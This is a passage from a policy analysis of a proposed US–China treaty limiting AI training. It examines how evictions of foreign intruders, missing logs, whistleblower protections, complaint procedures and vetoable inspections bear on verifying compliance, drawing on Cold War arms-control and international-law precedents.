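Timing is the weakest of these. An honest laboratory has good reason to tighten its security just before an important training run, because it will soon have valuable new weights to protect. Timing is more informative if the judge knows how the laboratory usually behaves. Graybeal, the former American commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979 that anyone assessing possible Soviet cheating had to consider both "normal" and "altered" practices. American officials had done this in 1974, when the Soviets began hiding much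 more of their work on strategic weapons. None of this concealment prevented verification, but the officials raised the matter because the practice was spreading, and in early 1975 they concluded that it had stopped spreading. A judge could likewise compare the isolation with the laboratory's response to its last few intrusions.

A company-wide measure is usually innocent, but a measure confined to one cluster isn't necessarily suspicious, because security staff often isolate only the machines an intruder has reached. Comparing the measure's scope with the intruder's path reveals more. If the stolen account could reach four clusters and the laboratory disconnected only the one that later drew so much power, the laboratory should explain why it left the other three connected.

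Missing records are stronger evidence because staff defending the network need the logs to find out which machines the intruder touched, and would normally copy them before wiping anything. The logs could still be missing for innocent reasons. For instance, the intruder may have erased them to hide its tracks, or the laboratory may routinely delete them after thirty days. The laboratory should be able to support such an explanation with other records, such as a written deletion policy that predates the dispute.

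It could also prepare for such a dispute by sending the technical body a daily hash of each log, a short string of characters computed from the file. The hash reveals practically nothing about the contents, but anyone who later receives the log can recompute the hash, and changing a single line would give a different result. A match would prove that a surviving copy is unaltered, though not that the log was accurate when the laboratory wrote it.

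The best evidence is probably whether other verification continued, because an honest laboratory can evict intruders without touching the inspectors' instruments. This evidence is not conclusive, since a laboratory could leave the instruments running at one site while it trained a banned model at another.

No single sign should decide the matter, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that one in twenty sudden isolations hides a banned run, and that a cheating laboratory is three times as likely as an honest one to isolate a single cluster and five times as likely to have lost its logs. If the two signs are independent, together they raise the odds of cheating from 1:19 to 15:19, a probability of about 44 per cent. If the inspectors' meters also kept running, which is four times as likely at an honest laboratory, the probability falls to about 16 per cent. In practice the signs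 are often connected, since one clumsy clean-up can explain both a narrow isolation and a lost log.

The accused will hold most of the evidence. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships. Because Albania controlled the area, the Court let Britain rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal alone. A judge could follow both parts of that decision by drawing inferences from missing job logs but not from the laboratory's refusal to explain how it detected the intruder.

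### False records and attacks on servers

If the laboratory feeds the intruder a false job log, Beijing could call this deliberate concealment, since the log's only purpose is to mislead its reader. The draft does not protect the intruder's access, so that complaint probably fails, as a complaint about an eviction would. The complaint is much stronger if the technical body receives the same false figures, because verification under Article VII relies partly on what operators declare.

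Decoys are harder to judge, because the best bait for a thief is an impressive new model. If a decoy's records show a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, an honest laboratory has created false evidence that its country is cheating. The laboratory could warn the technical body about the decoy, but that body shares everything with Beijing, so the Chinese service would soon know which system was fake. Keeping training figures out of decoys would be safer.

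If Washington disables the intruder's servers in China, the question is again whether they were being used lawfully. If the intrusion was unlawful, the draft doesn't protect a server used only for it. But the same server may also store traffic that the Chinese service intercepted lawfully. Washington could hardly defend the attack as a countermeasure, because it has said that pure espionage isn't wrongful. It couldn't rely on Article XII either, because collecting intelligence is not building superintelligence.

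### The employee who informs a foreign government

Suppose an engineer at the laboratory tells a Chinese diplomat that the company is running an undeclared cluster, and American police arrest the engineer for espionage. The non-interference clause does not cover human sources, but Article X(2) of the MIRI draft protects anyone who "in good faith" gives credible information about a violation to the coalition "or a Party". The engineer may therefore inform the Chinese government directly, without first telling the technical body or any American authority.

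The protection covers employees, contractors, suppliers and officials, as well as relatives and close associates who helped them or are at risk. Governments must prevent dismissal, lawsuits, criminal charges and imprisonment, and a confidentiality agreement cannot block a protected disclosure. Parties also offer whistleblowers asylum and "coordinate secure transit". Taken literally, this could require the United States to help someone it regards as a spy leave for China.

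Scher and colleagues included these rules because spies and satellites may miss a secret project, and because people working on one may fear superintelligence. The rules also partly make up for the access Beijing loses through evictions, since an engineer knows what a computing job was for, which may not be clear from a log.

Cases are harder to judge when the engineer also hands over model weights or training methods. Washington can argue that these are not information about a violation and prosecute that part alone. But a training log that proves the violation may contain the company's methods on every page. A sensible test would be whether the engineer took much more than was needed to make the report credible. Payment also complicates these cases, because the draft doesn't exclude paid informants. Its commentary considers rewards but warns that they might look like paying citizens to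 betray their countries. An intelligence service could recruit an engineer for ordinary espionage and have a report about the treaty ready as a defense in case of arrest.

The engineer might instead lend the Chinese service a working password. That is hard to describe as providing information, because the service can then take anything the account can access. The proposed clause leaves a small gap here, since it treats access as unauthorised if the permission came from theft, bribery or deception, but an engineer could sincerely volunteer the password without any of these. The drafter could add permission from "a person not entitled to give it". Even without those words, the laboratory could cancel the account, because ending access is not interference under the clause.

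Mistreating a whistleblower violates the agreement, but the Executive Council has to find that a violation occurred, and the accused member could block that finding. The engineer might stay in prison while the two governments disagreed. Someone other than the prosecuting government, perhaps a judge with access to secret evidence, should be able to review the charges quickly and establish whether the engineer is being prosecuted for the report or for a separate theft.

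### What a government reveals by complaining

Under Article XI, a government with a concern notifies the other government, the technical body's Director-General and the Executive Council. To complain about the eviction itself, Beijing would have to admit that its service had been using an administrator's account inside an American laboratory. American prosecutors could use the admission, and security staff elsewhere would start looking for the same methods. Even the date access ended would help the laboratory work out which of that week's changes had shut the service out.

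Beijing can avoid most of this by complaining about the suspected training run instead. Article IV bans the run regardless of how Beijing learned of it, so the complaint could cite power use and chip purchases and leave out the job logs. Formal complaints about evictions should therefore be rare. A government that files one may have little evidence of a violation, or may mainly want to make the laboratory hesitate before evicting intruders again.

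The United States took a similar approach after it saw signs in 1973 and 1974 that a Soviet SA-5 air-defence radar was tracking ballistic missiles in a way the ABM Treaty might forbid. It raised the matter in the consultative commission, the Soviets denied any forbidden test, and the activity soon stopped. Graybeal cited this as proof that the commission could discuss a sensitive issue without exposing intelligence sources. A senior intelligence officer sat on the American delegation to protect those sources, and Graybeal knew of no case in which secrecy had prevented a complaint.

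Confidentiality also made it easier to admit a lapse. The commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, told the committee that the Soviets would tolerate almost any accusation in private but resented public ones. In 1976 the Soviets fell behind in dismantling 41 old missile launchers, and told the Americans before the Americans could raise it. They promised to finish by 1 June and agreed that no more submarines carrying replacement missiles would begin sea trials until they had. The promise about the submarines would be a useful model for AI, where a laboratory could leave a disputed cluster idle until its government had answered.

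These advantages only partly carry over to an intrusion. Privacy keeps a complaint from the public and other countries, but the accused government, which can shut the source down, hears all of it. A satellite keeps working after a complaint based on its pictures, but a stolen account may be shut off within hours. Beijing cannot solve this by giving its evidence only to the technical body, because that body must share everything with Washington. Negotiators could let the body withhold a source from the accused government, but that government would then have to answer evidence it had not seen.

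The privacy rule was also weaker than it looked because, as Graybeal explained, neither commissioner could veto publication by the other's government. In February 1978 the United States released a paper on compliance, and the Soviet Union objected the following month. The MIRI draft provides for closed technical sessions but has no general rule that disputes stay private. Privacy is also at risk from the laboratory, which may want to publish an account of the intrusion to warn its customers or reassure its shareholders.

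Consultation can be slow as well. In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviets were building missile silos of an unfamiliar design. The Soviets said they were launch-control facilities, but the United States did not close the matter until early 1977, when it had enough intelligence to believe them. A dispute over a six-day training run would have to be settled much faster.

An accused government may also answer with a complaint of its own. The Soviets once questioned 177 abandoned American launchers, some of which Washington had already sold, and Graybeal thought they did so partly to balance American complaints. SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), settled the matter by excluding those launchers from its limits. If Beijing complained about an eviction, Washington would probably complain about the intrusion. Graybeal thought it was a mistake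 to make settling one complaint depend on settling another. That applies here too, because neither an unlawful intrusion nor a banned training run excuses the other.

### When the laboratory is a private company

Washington might answer any of these complaints by saying that a private company took the measure. Under the general rules in the articles on state responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is not usually responsible for private conduct. It is responsible if it instructed, directed or controlled the conduct, if the company was using governmental powers that the state's law gave it, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. In 1980, for example, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the continuing occupation of the American embassy in Tehran after Iran's leaders endorsed it.

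An eviction would probably not count as an act of the United States if the FBI had only warned that someone had stolen a password, but it would if officials had ordered a particular cluster disconnected and its logs wiped. In cases between these, a judge would have to look at how closely officials supervised the work. The US government can safely say afterwards that the eviction was lawful, but it should avoid claiming it as a government operation.

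A government cannot excuse a banned run, or an act that the proposed clause forbids, on the grounds that a private company did it, because governments must prevent both and need domestic laws to do so. A government that cannot compel a laboratory to hand over its logs may be unable to answer a complaint within the five days the draft allows, even if the laboratory did nothing wrong.

### Inspections that the accused can block

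If the answer doesn't satisfy Beijing, Article XI lets it ask the Executive Council for help. The Council can have the technical body gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. Beijing can also request a challenge inspection. If it has credible information, it may do so under Article X without waiting the five days.

Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours. Until then, foreign officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. That would stop staff from driving away with racks of chips, but they could still wipe disks or send files out over the network. The inspected and requesting governments must both approve the inspectors, so the technical body keeps lists of acceptable people in advance.

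However, the United States and China decide by consensus on the Council, so the United States could block an inspection of an American laboratory by voting no. The limit of twenty inspections a year in any one country hardly matters to these two members, because each can veto every request. It gives more protection to countries such as France and India, which would have no vote if the two members agreed to inspect their sites.

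Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within twelve hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. The convention's Article IX also lets a state still in doubt after 60 days request a special session of all the members. The MIRI draft has no such assembly for Beijing to turn to.

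A better voting rule doesn't guarantee that states will use the procedure. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Its members asked inspectors in 2003 to stay ready for one, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, was still reporting on that readiness in 2025 (*Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*). In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. Syria could not have vetoed a request for a challenge inspection, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the states that bombed it should have made one instead. The paper also questions why they chose one of the targets.

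Members have the right to vote against an inspection, and the draft attaches no penalty to blocking one this way. Refusing access after the Council has approved an inspection would be a violation, but the Council must also approve any finding of violation, so Washington could block a penalty too. Withdrawal would be a poor response for Beijing, which would have to give twelve months' notice and then remove its own large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

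Beijing has one peaceful means of pressure that needs no vote. Under Article IV(2), every training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either may withhold it. China could refuse to approve new American runs until Washington allowed the inspection. This would hurt American companies, including those not involved in the dispute, and Washington could retaliate in the same way. Refusing approval also would not stop a secret run, since nobody would have submitted it for approval.

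The remaining option is force. A government with credible evidence may take Protective Actions, including sabotage and military strikes, without asking the Council first. The draft presumes that training beyond its limits without the technical body's authorisation aims at superintelligence, so evidence of a banned run could be enough. The Council reviews the action afterwards, when the attacker can veto a finding that it overreacted. The draft therefore makes it procedurally easier to sabotage a laboratory than to inspect it. Scher and colleagues hoped that short deadlines would persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but there may never be a ruling in a dispute between the two members.

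An eviction should not count as credible evidence for this purpose, because honest laboratories evict intruders too. The treaty could say so expressly, which would make a government less likely to mistake losing access to a network for the start of a race.

The chemical convention's voting rule excludes both the accuser and the accused, which would leave nobody to vote on a council of two. Negotiators could enlarge the council or give the decision to a small panel, with one expert chosen by each government and a third whom both had accepted before any dispute arose. But Washington and Beijing may both be unwilling to let outsiders send inspectors into their most sensitive laboratories.

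If they are not, the draft already contains part of an alternative. Article VII(3) requires chips to be switched off if the technical body decides it cannot adequately verify their use. At present the accused could veto that decision as well. Without the veto, a government that refused an inspection would have to shut down the disputed cluster until verification resumed. It could protect the laboratory's secrets for as long as it liked, but could not use the cluster in the meantime. The rule would work only for clusters already known to inspectors, because inspectors would have to confirm on site that the chips were off.
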